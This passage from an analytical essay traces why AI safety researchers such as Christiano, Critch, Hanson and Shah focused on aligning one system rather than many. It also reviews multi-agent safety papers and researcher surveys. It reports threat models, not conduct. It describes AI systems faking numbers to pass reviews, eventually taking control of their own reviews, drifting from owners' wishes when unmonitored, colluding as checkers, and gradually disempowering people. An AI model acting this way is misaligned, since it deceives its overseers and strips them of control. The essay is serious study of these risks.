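Like his later competitiveness requirement, however, this division leaves out conflicts between the owners of safe AI.

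### Why he worked on the technical part

In a 2018 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that competitive pressure to develop AI was in some sense "the only reason there's a problem". If everyone's property were completely secure, people who worried about AI could keep what they had and go slowly. He then qualified this, saying that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people would still want to get rich quickly.

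Christiano blamed competition for the problem, but he worked on the assistant for reasons of cost. He thought the outcome depended most on how hard alignment turns out to be, then on how people behave, and less on research done in advance. But increasing technical research by 10% would be very cheap, while a similar change in how people behave would be an enormous project. Suppose that a 10% improvement in behaviour reduced the risk three times as much as a 10% increase in research, but cost 30 times as much. A dollar would then do ten times as much good if it went to research.

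He also thought early research would show how hard the problem is. If the problem turns out to need a drastic political response, people should find that out as soon as possible, and the evidence would make them more willing to coordinate.

Christiano did think about coordination between developers. He had written a blog post about how a company could organise itself so that outsiders could trust it later. In the interview he said that safety agreements are difficult because one firm can hardly prove to another that it is keeping its promise without giving away its research. The firms could accept monitors the other side trusts, or share everything and compensate whoever was ahead. These are arrangements between people and companies, and he did not turn them into a research problem about several AI systems.

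His narrow definition of alignment, which he set out in a post the same year, also separates the two topics. He told 80,000 Hours that safety is broader than alignment and includes political work and other ways that AI might go badly. An aligned system can still make mistakes or be bad at negotiating.

Christiano told Filan that alignment made up perhaps half of the risk in the early period, when cognitive work passes from people to AI. Much of the other half was the risk that AI would change what people want, for instance by arguing more persuasively than any human. People might then survive but spend the future on something they would once have considered a mistake.

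Christiano's concern with the first handover, which he had expressed in his talk, also fits his view of this early period. He told Filan that AI systems will not yet be competent enough to do much about the risks themselves, so people will have to do that work. If people manage to build AI systems that look after human interests, those systems could later help prevent wars and solve other coordination problems. He saw no other way for people to come safely through such rapid change.

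### Several developers at once

Wiblin also passed on a listener's question about what would happen if several companies or countries built very powerful AI at the same time and only some of it was aligned. Christiano did not expect this to happen at a single moment, but he said that, roughly, if 10% of the AI systems were aligned, people would get about 10% of the value they would if all of them were.

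The reasoning is the same whether the systems fight or make deals. If ten equally strong systems fight until one has everything, an aligned one wins a tenth of the time. If they foresee this and divide everything up instead, the aligned one should get about a tenth. Christiano had no strong preference between the two outcomes, and he thought AI systems would eventually be better than people at finding the peaceful one.

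He was less sure about the short term, when AI might become very good at fighting wars before it became any good at diplomacy. That would be a reason to study how AI systems negotiate, but he didn't draw this conclusion in the interview.

Christiano told Filan that the great majority of possible outcomes involve many actors with considerable power, so it had felt strange to him that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave these multipolar outcomes only one chapter.

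### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano worked out this kind of reasoning more carefully in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could "steal" it by making any first move and then using it too. Both players would then always win, which is impossible.

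Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People control most of the world's resources, and unaligned AI controls the rest.
2. People have aligned AI systems that think as well as the unaligned ones.
3. Whatever strategy unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can gain about as much by an analogous strategy. (This is the strategy-stealing assumption.)
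4. Groups with equal resources and equally good strategies can expect equal shares.
5. People's share of influence over the future should therefore be at least about as large as their share of resources today.

The influence in the third step has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different goals. Unaligned AI may have precise goals, while people may need centuries to decide on theirs, so people need a version of the strategy that lets them choose later.

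Suppose people hold 90% of the world's resources and unaligned AI holds 10%. The people divide into nine groups with 10% each. If the unaligned AI finds that it can grow fastest by building automated factories in the desert and reinvesting all the profits, each of the nine groups has its own AI do the same. The ten groups then differ only in what they will eventually do with their wealth, so each can expect a tenth of the total, and people keep about 90%. They might do better, because the nine groups could cooperate against the tenth. In Christiano's own example, people hold 99%, and he credits the AI researcher Jessica Taylor with the argument from symmetry.

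The second step explains why Christiano thought alignment was so important in a world with many AI systems. If people don't know how to align AI, unaligned systems can think in ways that people cannot copy, and the rest of the argument fails. So the obvious problem to study is how to give one group an assistant as capable as any unaligned system. The groups don't need to separately solve how their assistants interact, because each group can copy whatever works.

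However, the assumption can fail in other ways, and Christiano wrote about it partly to find them. Some people may not try to influence the long-run future, because they don't understand it or don't care about it. If people in the example spent half of their resources on other things, they would have 45 units against the AI's 10, or about 82% of the influence instead of 90%. Christiano thought this would be a one-time loss that didn't undermine the rest of the argument.

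He also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If they handed over half, they would have 45 units against 55 and would lose their majority.

Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes when they tell an assistant what to do, so an assistant that respects its user's wishes would repeat those mistakes, while an unaligned AI would exploit them. Christiano answered that he expected users to ask for something more like money, along with control of the company that makes it, rather than give orders such as "start a car company". The assistant would draw on everything the unaligned systems know about which resources are worth having. Dai suspected that Christiano meant narrow wishes when he argued that the assistant would be safe, and much broader ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano replied that he meant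 what the user would prefer on reflection, and the discussion ended up mostly about what counts as a short-term preference.

Another commenter pointed out that an unaligned AI might hide its existence and then kill everyone. In principle, people could have used the same strategy, but they would not have known they had an opponent.

The argument is about how people and AI divide influence, and it treats the total as fixed. This is another gap, and it matters for the comparison with Hanson. If the ten groups fought a war that destroyed half of everything, people might still end up with 90% of what was left. The argument doesn't show that groups with equally good assistants will avoid such a war.

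### Failure without a single winner

A few months earlier, in the essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano had described a distributed failure, in which no single project needs to overtake the world. In the first part, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and they gradually lose what they cannot measure. In the second, training leads some AI systems to seek influence. They behave well while this helps them, and then many of them fail together during some shock.

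Christiano gave Filan a more detailed version of how this might happen. Imagine an AI system that acts like an employee who cares only about good performance reviews:

1. The system fakes some numbers and gets a good review for the week.
2. Its owners find out the following week. They change the training so that anything they regret within a month counts against it.
3. The system stops faking numbers that its owners would notice within a month. Its work improves, and the owners have no complaints.
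4. The owners repeat this, with longer periods, whenever they find a new problem.
5. Eventually the only trick left is one that nobody can undo, such as taking control of the reviews themselves. If AI systems do nearly all the work, many of them might do this together.

Each fix works on all the problems the owners have seen so far, so they have little reason to stop. Worried owners may also think that if they hold back, someone more careless will go ahead. This story may involve billions of systems made by many companies, but each system is failing its own user. Someone who expected this kind of disaster could sensibly spend a career working on the case of one overseer and one assistant.

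Hanson replied to the essay on his blog in 2019. He treated the problem as what economists call an agency problem, in which someone acts on another person's behalf but has different interests. He had found nothing in economics to suggest that such problems become much worse as agents become smarter. For example, he doubted that a 12-year-old ruler would be worse off with abler advisers to choose from.

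Christiano's conversation with Filan addresses this objection. He accepted the comparison with a bad employee, but said the difference was scale. There might be ten such employees for every human being, and their jobs would include checking one another's work and fighting wars. A young ruler who finds out that an adviser has been stealing can ask somebody else to arrest him, but Christiano worries that there might be nobody else to ask.

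Hanson could answer that AI systems working for different owners would have reasons to expose one another, just as rival advisers do. That is plausible if their faults differ, but less so if companies train them by similar methods and they all try to get good reviews. Hanson and Christiano therefore disagree about whether AI systems would fail independently, which is a separate question from how quickly AI arrives.

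### Critch's competing companies

Hanson thought Christiano worried too much about agents that fail the people they serve. In 2021 Critch criticised the emphasis on alignment from the other side, arguing that people might die out even if AI systems served their owners fairly well. His main story goes like this:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of managers, and companies that don't use it lose out to those that do.
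2. The most automated companies negotiate faster and trade mostly with one another. New factories run by robots can build nearly anything.
3. Together these companies form a network, which Critch calls the production web, that no longer needs anything from companies outside it.
4. Company directors can't tell whether the companies still serve them, and regulators can't keep up.
5. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

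Critch told two more versions of the story, one with engineers automated before managers and one with banks that adapt to the change, and both ended the same way. He therefore thought the cause was competitive pressure rather than any particular company. He compared it to friends walking to a restaurant. If the person in front stops, somebody else leads, and it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade one person to stay behind.

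Christiano replied in the comments that the stories would basically be resolved if single-single alignment worked. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. A company with aligned AI would also automate its work, trade with other companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but its shareholders could still decide what to do with the proceeds. If oxygen was running out, aligned companies would try as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for their machines.

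Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had read the stories the same way. She accepted that AI systems with different users might harm one another, but she could not find this in what Critch described.

Critch answered that he had meant the stories to show a failure of bargaining and should have made this clearer. Each company would prefer that they all slow down, but none could bring that about alone.

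### The automated chief executive

They argued most closely about a company with an AI as its chief executive. Critch described how he thought this would go wrong. At first the directors meet the AI regularly to correct its course. Later they notice the meetings make the company slower than its competitors, so they tell the AI to act without them. The AI warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

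Suppose there are two companies, and the figures below represent how well things turn out for each board, including how much control it keeps.

| | Company B keeps the meetings | Company B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps the meetings** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 12 |
| **Company A drops them** | A gets 12, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Whatever company B does, company A does better by dropping the meetings, and the same is true for B. So both drop them and get 6, when they could have had 10. Even if each company's AI cared only about its own board and advised it honestly, both companies would still get 6. The boards could avoid this with an agreement that each could enforce, but Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.

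Christiano thought the AI in this story was plainly misaligned. An AI that drifts away from what the directors want whenever they stop checking is the kind of system that alignment research aims to prevent. He compared it to somebody who takes your belongings and won't return them unless you come and check every day.

If Christiano is right, the numbers in the table depend on how good alignment is. If the AI did what the directors wanted even when nobody was watching, the companies would lose very little by dropping the meetings. Both might then get 11 instead of 6, and they would have nothing to bargain over.

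Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He didn't expect any method to make a system perfectly aligned, and small faults could add up. If every decision preserved 99.99% of what people care about, 10,000 decisions in a row would preserve about 37%, and a million would preserve almost nothing. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but he didn't think the faults in the story were small, since the shareholders ended up with nothing.

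One commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch might have different ideas of what the meetings involve. It would be natural to call an AI slightly misaligned if a small team could fix it in a couple of days, but it would be a central example of misalignment if fixing it took a large part of the effort that went into training it. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected the meetings to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

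### Whether competition would squeeze people out

Critch also thought that companies that aimed only to acquire more resources would tend to beat companies that spent something on people. Christiano agreed, but thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if most people saved 99% of their income and one person saved 95%, that person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is smaller, at about 31%. He added that taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

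Critch accepted that keeping people alive would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares only about efficiency. That group's companies grow faster, so the other culture copies them to keep up. The efficient parts of both cultures then work well together and gradually take over from the people who created them.

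Christiano asked for a concrete example. He imagined American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product, and could not see why they would cooperate better than the two governments did. An American company that gave its methods away to Chinese companies would lose to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But then they would have solved a bargaining problem, and Critch had not explained why companies that ignore human interests would be better at solving it than anyone else.

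Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely about advanced AI, thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than $54 trillion of the world's output of more than $130 trillion. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them about a coming disaster, and the governments would be few enough to make a deal. Shulman thought reasonably good single-single alignment would remove most of the risk.

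Another participant described how war might happen anyway. Military AI systems could be honest with their leaders but bad at bargaining. They might sincerely recommend automatic threats as a way to keep the peace, and the resulting war might move too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to hand over such decisions permanently to a system that was so bad at forecasting. The participant was less confident, since leaders who saw AI do well at other things might assume it was good at this too.

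That story is the discussion's clearest example of a disaster with little single-single misalignment. It depends on AI competent enough for people to trust it with weapons but not competent enough to see that its threats are dangerous. It is hard to say whether there will be such a period. Christiano had told 80,000 Hours that AI might become good at war before it became good at diplomacy.

Kosoy and Shulman both thought that aligned AI could do some of the research on cooperation. People who had solved single-single alignment could ask their first assistant to design one that cooperates better. Christiano gave much the same reason for concentrating on the first handover. Both arguments work only if the assistant has time to help before its owners get into a conflict. Kosoy thought the idea plausible but wanted more research.

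### What a new researcher should work on

Critch argued that one more careful thinker would add little to the work of making AI systems do what they are told, because technology companies worth trillions of dollars already want this. He thought a new person could do more good by working on how AI systems and their owners could bargain with one another, because very few researchers who worried about extinction were doing so. Shlegeris's argument about slow takeoff supports the same conclusion, because a slow takeoff would give companies more time and more reason to work on alignment.

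Christiano noted that the companies in Critch's story try and fail to make their systems do what they want, and that they choose less aligned systems because those are more capable. If better research made aligned systems more capable, the companies would have less reason to make that choice. Critch replied that companies would stop improving alignment once a system was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, and that this level of reliability might be far short of what humanity needs to survive.

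Critch and Christiano agreed on more than this may suggest. Critch wrote that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said they broadly agreed about that. Critch wasn't asking Christiano to change his own work, and said his advice was meant for people who had yet to choose a subject. Christiano did not claim that alignment was the most important problem.

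Christiano and Critch still disagreed about which research on cooperation was worth doing. Critch recommended work on training several AI systems together, and on computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Christiano was sceptical of both. He thought that aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do, and that it was generally more useful to improve how existing people and institutions cooperate. This view is somewhat similar to Hanson's, although Christiano didn't make such improvements the subject of his own research.

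Rohin Shah, who summarised the discussion for an alignment newsletter, thought that fixing either failure would make Critch's story implausible. He leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought their interest in a subject mattered more.

Takeoff beliefs matter very little in this dispute. Critch gave at most about a 3% chance that one system would take over the world, and at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out. Christiano gave about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, which is a different event from one system taking over. But he never used fast takeoff to defend his priorities against Critch. He took Critch's world of many competing companies as given, and argued that single-single alignment was the best thing to work on there. His arguments for this would be just as strong if he had put the chance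 of a fast takeoff at 3%.

They also disagreed about whether companies would solve alignment without extra help, how much must be given up to preserve human values under competition, and whether technical research can make cooperation easier. People who agree about takeoff can still disagree about all of these.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Christiano's explanations show that by 2015 at the latest he had considered what happens when many people own AI, and that he had a reason to keep studying a single assistant. It is less clear whether this reason caused his choice.

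Christiano posed the steering problem in 2014, so an argument he first published in 2019 is unlikely to have made him start, though it may help explain why he continued. His division into technical and social solutions is better evidence because he wrote it within about a year of his first problem statements. He also states there how his views would change if he expected a foom.

He was also usually answering a different question. Wiblin asked him which work would help most, and in the discussion with Critch he hoped that their arguments would help junior researchers decide what to do. A person can give good reasons for working on a subject that he first took up because he was good at it. Christiano hinted at something like this in 2018, when he said that he didn't need to weigh every argument for working on other dangers, such as biological weapons, partly because he already knew where his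 own advantage lay. He had trained as a theorist, and he told Filan that he liked clever ideas.

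## Other researchers and surveys

Christiano may have focused on a single assistant partly because the problem suited a theorist, and any one researcher's choice of subject can have a personal reason like this. But other researchers also doubted that AI would jump suddenly and still worked on making one system do what people want. Others have also publicly stated both their forecasts and their research subjects, and some of them chose other subjects.

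### Four researchers who doubted sudden jumps

AI Impacts talked to Christiano, Hanson and the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, who were all optimistic that people would solve AI safety "by default", without extra effort from those who give special weight to the long-term future. Shah summarised the conversations in issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that all four found discontinuities, or sudden jumps in AI progress, relatively unlikely. He added that they thought the problem would be easier to solve once people knew more about powerful AI, and that machine learning researchers would try to fix it as the evidence grew.

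AI Impacts chose these researchers for their optimism, and people who expect gradual progress have more reason to be optimistic. The researchers' agreement therefore doesn't show how common their forecast was. It is more useful for comparing what people with similar forecasts went on to do.

Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut this to 5%. He thought this reduction was enough to make the work very valuable.

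Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without that extra effort. His biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was that he considered a gradual takeoff much more likely than a discontinuous one. If takeoff were discontinuous, he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, though he was much less sure of this number. Together, these estimates imply a probability of at most about 14% for a discontinuous takeoff, since 70% of anything higher would exceed his total risk of 10%.

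Shah's forecast strongly affected how much he worried, but he was still most concerned with how to create an AI system that is trying to do what you want. This is almost exactly Christiano's definition of alignment.

Shah also worried less than most researchers about developers racing one another, because he thought it was a bad trade for everyone: a developer that goes a little faster gains a little more control over the future but makes extinction a little more likely. Suppose a cautious company expects to have 10% of the influence over the future if humanity survives, and the risk of extinction is 5%. Its expected influence is 9.5%. If racing would raise its share to 11% and the risk to 20%, its expected influence would fall to 8.8%, so it should stay cautious.

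Shah said that he would worry more if racing made a decisive strategic advantage much more likely. If the company's share would rise to 50%, its expected influence after racing would be 40%, and it would be tempted to race. By this argument, as by the one about arms races under Adamczewski's article, people who expect one winner have a reason to study competing developers.

Gleave saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress, because AI seemed to be advancing through more computation rather than fundamental insights. He also doubted that people would build a system that could fight all of humanity after starting with no resources or legal protections. He supported safety research because some organisations were trying very hard to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the field was not doing enough good science and engineering to make systems safe and reliable. All of his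 points, including the technical problem of getting information about what humans want, apply to one system at a time.

Hanson thought it worthwhile for perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to AI risk, but not for society to spend much effort on it yet. He also worried that the subject had thousands of "fans" who would predict doom too confidently, and that people would stop listening when nothing happened.

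Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's argument, although it partly implied that Shah should not be doing safety research. He mainly objected to Hanson's claim that the losses from having a smarter agent work for you are limited. He had looked for economic research on this and had not found much. Shah and Hanson thus had similar views about takeoff but chose different subjects.

### Recent work on many AI systems

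Since 2025, a growing number of researchers have written about risks from many AI systems at once. The expectation of a foom may have kept earlier researchers focused on one system, and doubts about foom are among the reasons for the change in some of this work. But much of it starts from how companies already use AI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closest to stating the takeoff explanation. They write that most work on existential risk from AI, including technical research on keeping AI honest, was motivated by scenarios in which people deliberately misuse AI or a misaligned system acts abruptly to secure a decisive strategic advantage. They present an alternative scenario in which AI spreads without any sudden jump in ability.

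They give no evidence of what individual researchers believed when choosing their subjects. Christiano is an awkward case for their account. They cite his essay *What failure looks like* for the view that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, yet he later posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which concerns keeping AI honest.

Their scenario for a government shows why they think aligning one system is not enough:

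1. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have a reason to keep citizens reasonably content.
2. AI takes over most of this work, and governments live mainly on taxes from AI profits.
3. Governments have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to reverse the change.

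In this scenario, every AI system could do exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want people to align whole societal systems, such as the economy and the state, instead of "merely(!)" aligning one powerful AI. However, one remedy they propose, an AI delegate that faithfully represents a person's interests, requires solving single-single alignment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also contrasts their idea with accounts that assume a fast takeoff.

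Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) address takeoff more directly in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They consider the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining many minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They add that when developers reward models only for accurate reasoning, the models start to simulate several voices that question and correct one another.

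They conclude that people should put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. For example, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring algorithm for bias. They compare training a model on human feedback, today's main alignment method, to a parent correcting a child, and do not think it can work for billions of agents.

This is the takeoff explanation in reverse, since they reject a single winner and therefore study many agents. But one company could own all the agents, as it could own all of Drexler's services. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a path to superintelligence in which many AGI agents coordinate like the staff of a research institute and solve problems that none could solve alone. If one small project ran such a group and the group outgrew the rest of the world, that would be a foom made of many systems. People who expected it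 would have good reason to study how agents affect one another.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, blame a different assumption. They say the focus on individual systems rests on the expectation that AGI will arrive as one system that can do everything a person can. Instead, general ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents. They give the example of a financial report:

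- one agent divides up the work and writes the final summary;
- another searches for market news and company filings;
- another extracts revenue and income figures from the filings;
- another writes and runs code to analyse trends.

Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of agents to do work that no single agent in them could do alone, mainly because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They cite Drexler's CAIS model as a precedent. They say the change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduced a program that was much better at assigning tasks to the right agents, so their argument does not depend on takeoff speed.

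Their account of the earlier focus is less convincing. They list training on human feedback as a method designed for a single powerful system, but developers also use it on the language models they sell today. A company that wants a polite chatbot needs such a method whether it expects AGI to arrive as one system, as a network or not at all.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting AI agents trade in a market that is separate from the real economy, with reputations, audits and human checks. *Institutional AI* (2026), which builds on their work, is closer to Hanson's preference for law. Public rules state what agents may not do, monitors detect violations, and other programs impose penalties. The researchers have tested the idea on AI agents that compete in a simulated market and might collude. They argue that once agents can act strategically, people cannot rely on the agents' internal workings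 to keep them aligned.

### Deployment and method

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give practical reasons to study many systems. They expect companies and governments to adopt AI widely, and agents that act and adapt by themselves to have a competitive advantage. As people use more of these agents, the agents will interact more often. A developer can also run millions of copies of a model after training it once. This last reason would apply in either kind of takeoff, because a project that caused a foom could do the same.

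They give two reasons, neither involving takeoff, why researchers neglected these risks. Groups of advanced agents were still rare, and even one agent raised many unsolved problems.

One of their experiments shows how agents can fail together when each follows its training. They trained one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, on American driving rules, in which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, in which drivers move left. When the two had to make way for an emergency vehicle, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers deliberately gave the models opposite habits, so the result does not show how often real systems would clash. But both models had the same aim, so better alignment with that aim would not have settled which way to move.

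Hammond and colleagues also point out that some proposals for making AI safer already involve several systems, including AI safety via debate, which Christiano helped to propose, and Drexler's AI services. They warn that systems meant to check one another might collude. So a researcher with one principal in mind may still need to study several agents.

Two studies of teams of AI agents give similar reasons. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that people increasingly use groups of agents, while most safety research considers individual models. They compared groups with single agents on 12 tasks, in which the agents acted as a consultancy or a software team. The groups met business goals better but followed ethical instructions less well. Agents with a small part of the task tended to forget ethical limits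 on the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found a similar gap and traced part of it to agents leaving responsibility to one another. Making one agent the safety lead and giving them all the same document of safety requirements largely closed the gap. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

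These findings also matter for Christiano's amplification, because a copy of the assistant that sees only its own part of a question may drop an ethical limit even if the copies never conflict. An overseer who notices the omission might restore the limit when combining the answers.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, trace the focus on one system to how people do machine learning. Researchers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward for each action, and probabilities that an action taken in one situation leads to another. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The probabilities and rewards stay the same whatever policy it learns.

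Trivedi and colleagues argue that this stops being true once other people and systems react to the policy. The probabilities then depend on the policy itself:

*P*<sub>*π*</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ≠ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

Suppose a booking program learns from past data that restaurants hold every reservation. It reserves tables at three restaurants for each customer and cancels two at the last minute. Rival programs copy it, restaurants start to overbook, and a reservation no longer guarantees a table. The data were accurate only until people started using the program. Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar case, a Friday evening when restaurants are fully booked but have empty tables.

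Trivedi and colleagues use "singleton framing" for the habit of treating the AI as the only decision-maker and everyone else as part of its surroundings. Bostrom's singleton is different because it is a world order. A researcher could pick up the habit from a textbook without ever thinking about takeoff. They also say that concern about a single misaligned system, such as one that pursues its goal regardless of human values, shaped where safety researchers focused. They interpret the field's methods and do not trace how particular researchers learned them.

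These papers are not independent of one another, since Kulveit, Franklin, Joel Leibo (one of Trivedi's co-authors) and Sébastien Krier (one of Tomašev's) all co-wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues. Work on interactions between systems is also uncommon in at least one part of the literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers that connected the two fields on whether individually safe systems are safe together, but about 14 to 16% of papers in each category it examined discussed how competition undermines safety. Christiano's work has a similar imbalance.

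### Forecasts and subjects together

Yudkowsky expected foom and wanted to get one system's values right. Critch thought it very unlikely that one system would take over the world, and recommended research on how AI systems and their owners bargain. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast in which Critch gave a further 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Critch and Hanson both doubt foom and study many actors, but their timelines differ widely.

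Bostrom is harder to classify. *Superintelligence* is mostly about one dominant system, with a single chapter on multipolar outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues also mention his idea of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has removed conscious beings from it. In 2002 he had already described a slow catastrophe in which evolutionary pressures wear away what people value.

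| | Mainly one system | Mainly several systems or institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks foom unlikely** | Christiano, Shah, Gleave | Hanson, Drexler, Critch, Evans and colleagues |
| **Expects foom or leaves it open** | Yudkowsky | Tomašev and colleagues, Bostrom (in part) |

Christiano, Shah and Gleave are exceptions to the claim that only people who expect a foom study one system. The cases in the table's lower right-hand cell are the weakest, because none of these people both confidently expects a foom and works mainly on several systems. Bostrom wrote about several actors as one possibility among others, and Tomašev and colleagues ask people to take networks of agents seriously without ruling out a single dominant system.

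Some of the other placements are also debatable. Gleave's depends on the problems he described to AI Impacts, and he was later one of the advisers to Hammond and colleagues. Drexler's is uncertain because he allows that one organisation might own most of the services. Kulveit and colleagues fit neither row, because they argue that gradual progress would be dangerous, which is different from forecasting it. The report by Hammond and colleagues has dozens of authors, who may not all agree with every claim in it, let alone share a forecast.

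### Surveys of a wider group

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but the available ones ask about risk more than about research. In August 2017 Hanson ran a poll on Twitter that asked why AI risk was a priority now, if it was. People could choose between three answers:

- foom, in which one AI takes over the world;
- value drift, in which the future has bad values by default;
- collapse, in which property rights fail.

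Anyone who saw the poll could vote, so its voters were not a sample of AI safety researchers. A researcher who worried about all three had to choose one, and the list had no option for misuse or war.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran a more careful survey in August 2020 and published it the following year. They wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, most of them at leading research organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% between possible causes:

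| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. |
| Influence-seeking | Several systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. |
| Easily measured goals | AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. |
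| War | AI makes a war between humans much worse. |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe. |
| Other | Any other cause. |

The second and third scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The first is close to a foom with a bad ending.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Researchers disagreed widely, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less, and three quarters 20% or less.

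So by 2020 few of these researchers thought a catastrophe would most likely come from one system suddenly taking over. Yet that same year Critch and Krueger observed a focus on one system.

Of the survey respondents who said how their views had changed, 69% had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field, so some may have chosen their subject when they took the scenario more seriously. Clarke and his colleagues cautioned that respondents might have lowered this probability because other scenarios had come to seem relatively more likely, without finding fast takeoff less plausible.

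The answers are conditional on a catastrophe, so they are not probabilities of foom, and a researcher who considers foom less likely can give a higher answer. Suppose one researcher gives foom a 50% chance, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is 25%, of which 5 points come from foom, so this researcher answers 20%. Another researcher gives foom only a 5% chance, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and so answers about 30%.

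Other surveys of people who work on AI risk also don't show whether respondents expected one project or many to reach AGI. One, sent to about 117 people and answered by 44, asked how much existential risk came from too little technical safety research, and how much came from AI systems not doing what the people who deployed them intended. In February 2026, another survey asked leading figures in the field about existential risk, when AGI would arrive and where resources should go. The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

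Neither Hanson nor Clarke and his colleagues asked respondents whether they studied one system or several, or whether their view of takeoff had influenced that choice. A respondent who gave "Superintelligence" 70% and one who gave it 5% might both have been trying to align the same kind of assistant.

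## Rival explanations and how much three cases can decide

This report has no survey of how researchers chose their research topics, so it relies on the cases of Christiano, Hanson and Drexler instead. These look a little like a natural experiment, because all three doubted foom and went on to study different things.

### What a natural experiment requires

In an ordinary experiment, a researcher decides at random who gets a treatment, so the people who get it and those who don't are alike on average in everything else. In a natural experiment, chance or something close to it has already determined who gets the treatment. For example, towns where a candidate for mayor won by ten votes are probably much like towns where a similar candidate lost by ten, so a researcher can compare how the two groups fared afterwards.

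Dunning (2012), in *Standard natural experiments*, mentions close elections as one source of natural experiments. He considers such studies observational because no researcher planned the sorting into groups, and says that people discover natural experiments more than they design them. Another chapter of his book, *How plausible is as-if random?* (2012), treats random or "as-if random" assignment as the defining feature of a natural experiment. Without it, a simple comparison of the groups is much less credible, since another difference between them may explain the result.

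Not everyone uses the term "natural experiment" so strictly. *Natural Experiments* (Titiunik 2020) distinguishes three uses. In the strictest, somebody other than the researcher assigns the treatment at random. In another, an outside factor assigns it in a way that loosely resembles chance. In the loosest, a natural experiment is any non-randomised study that compares a treatment group with a control group, however people came to be in them.

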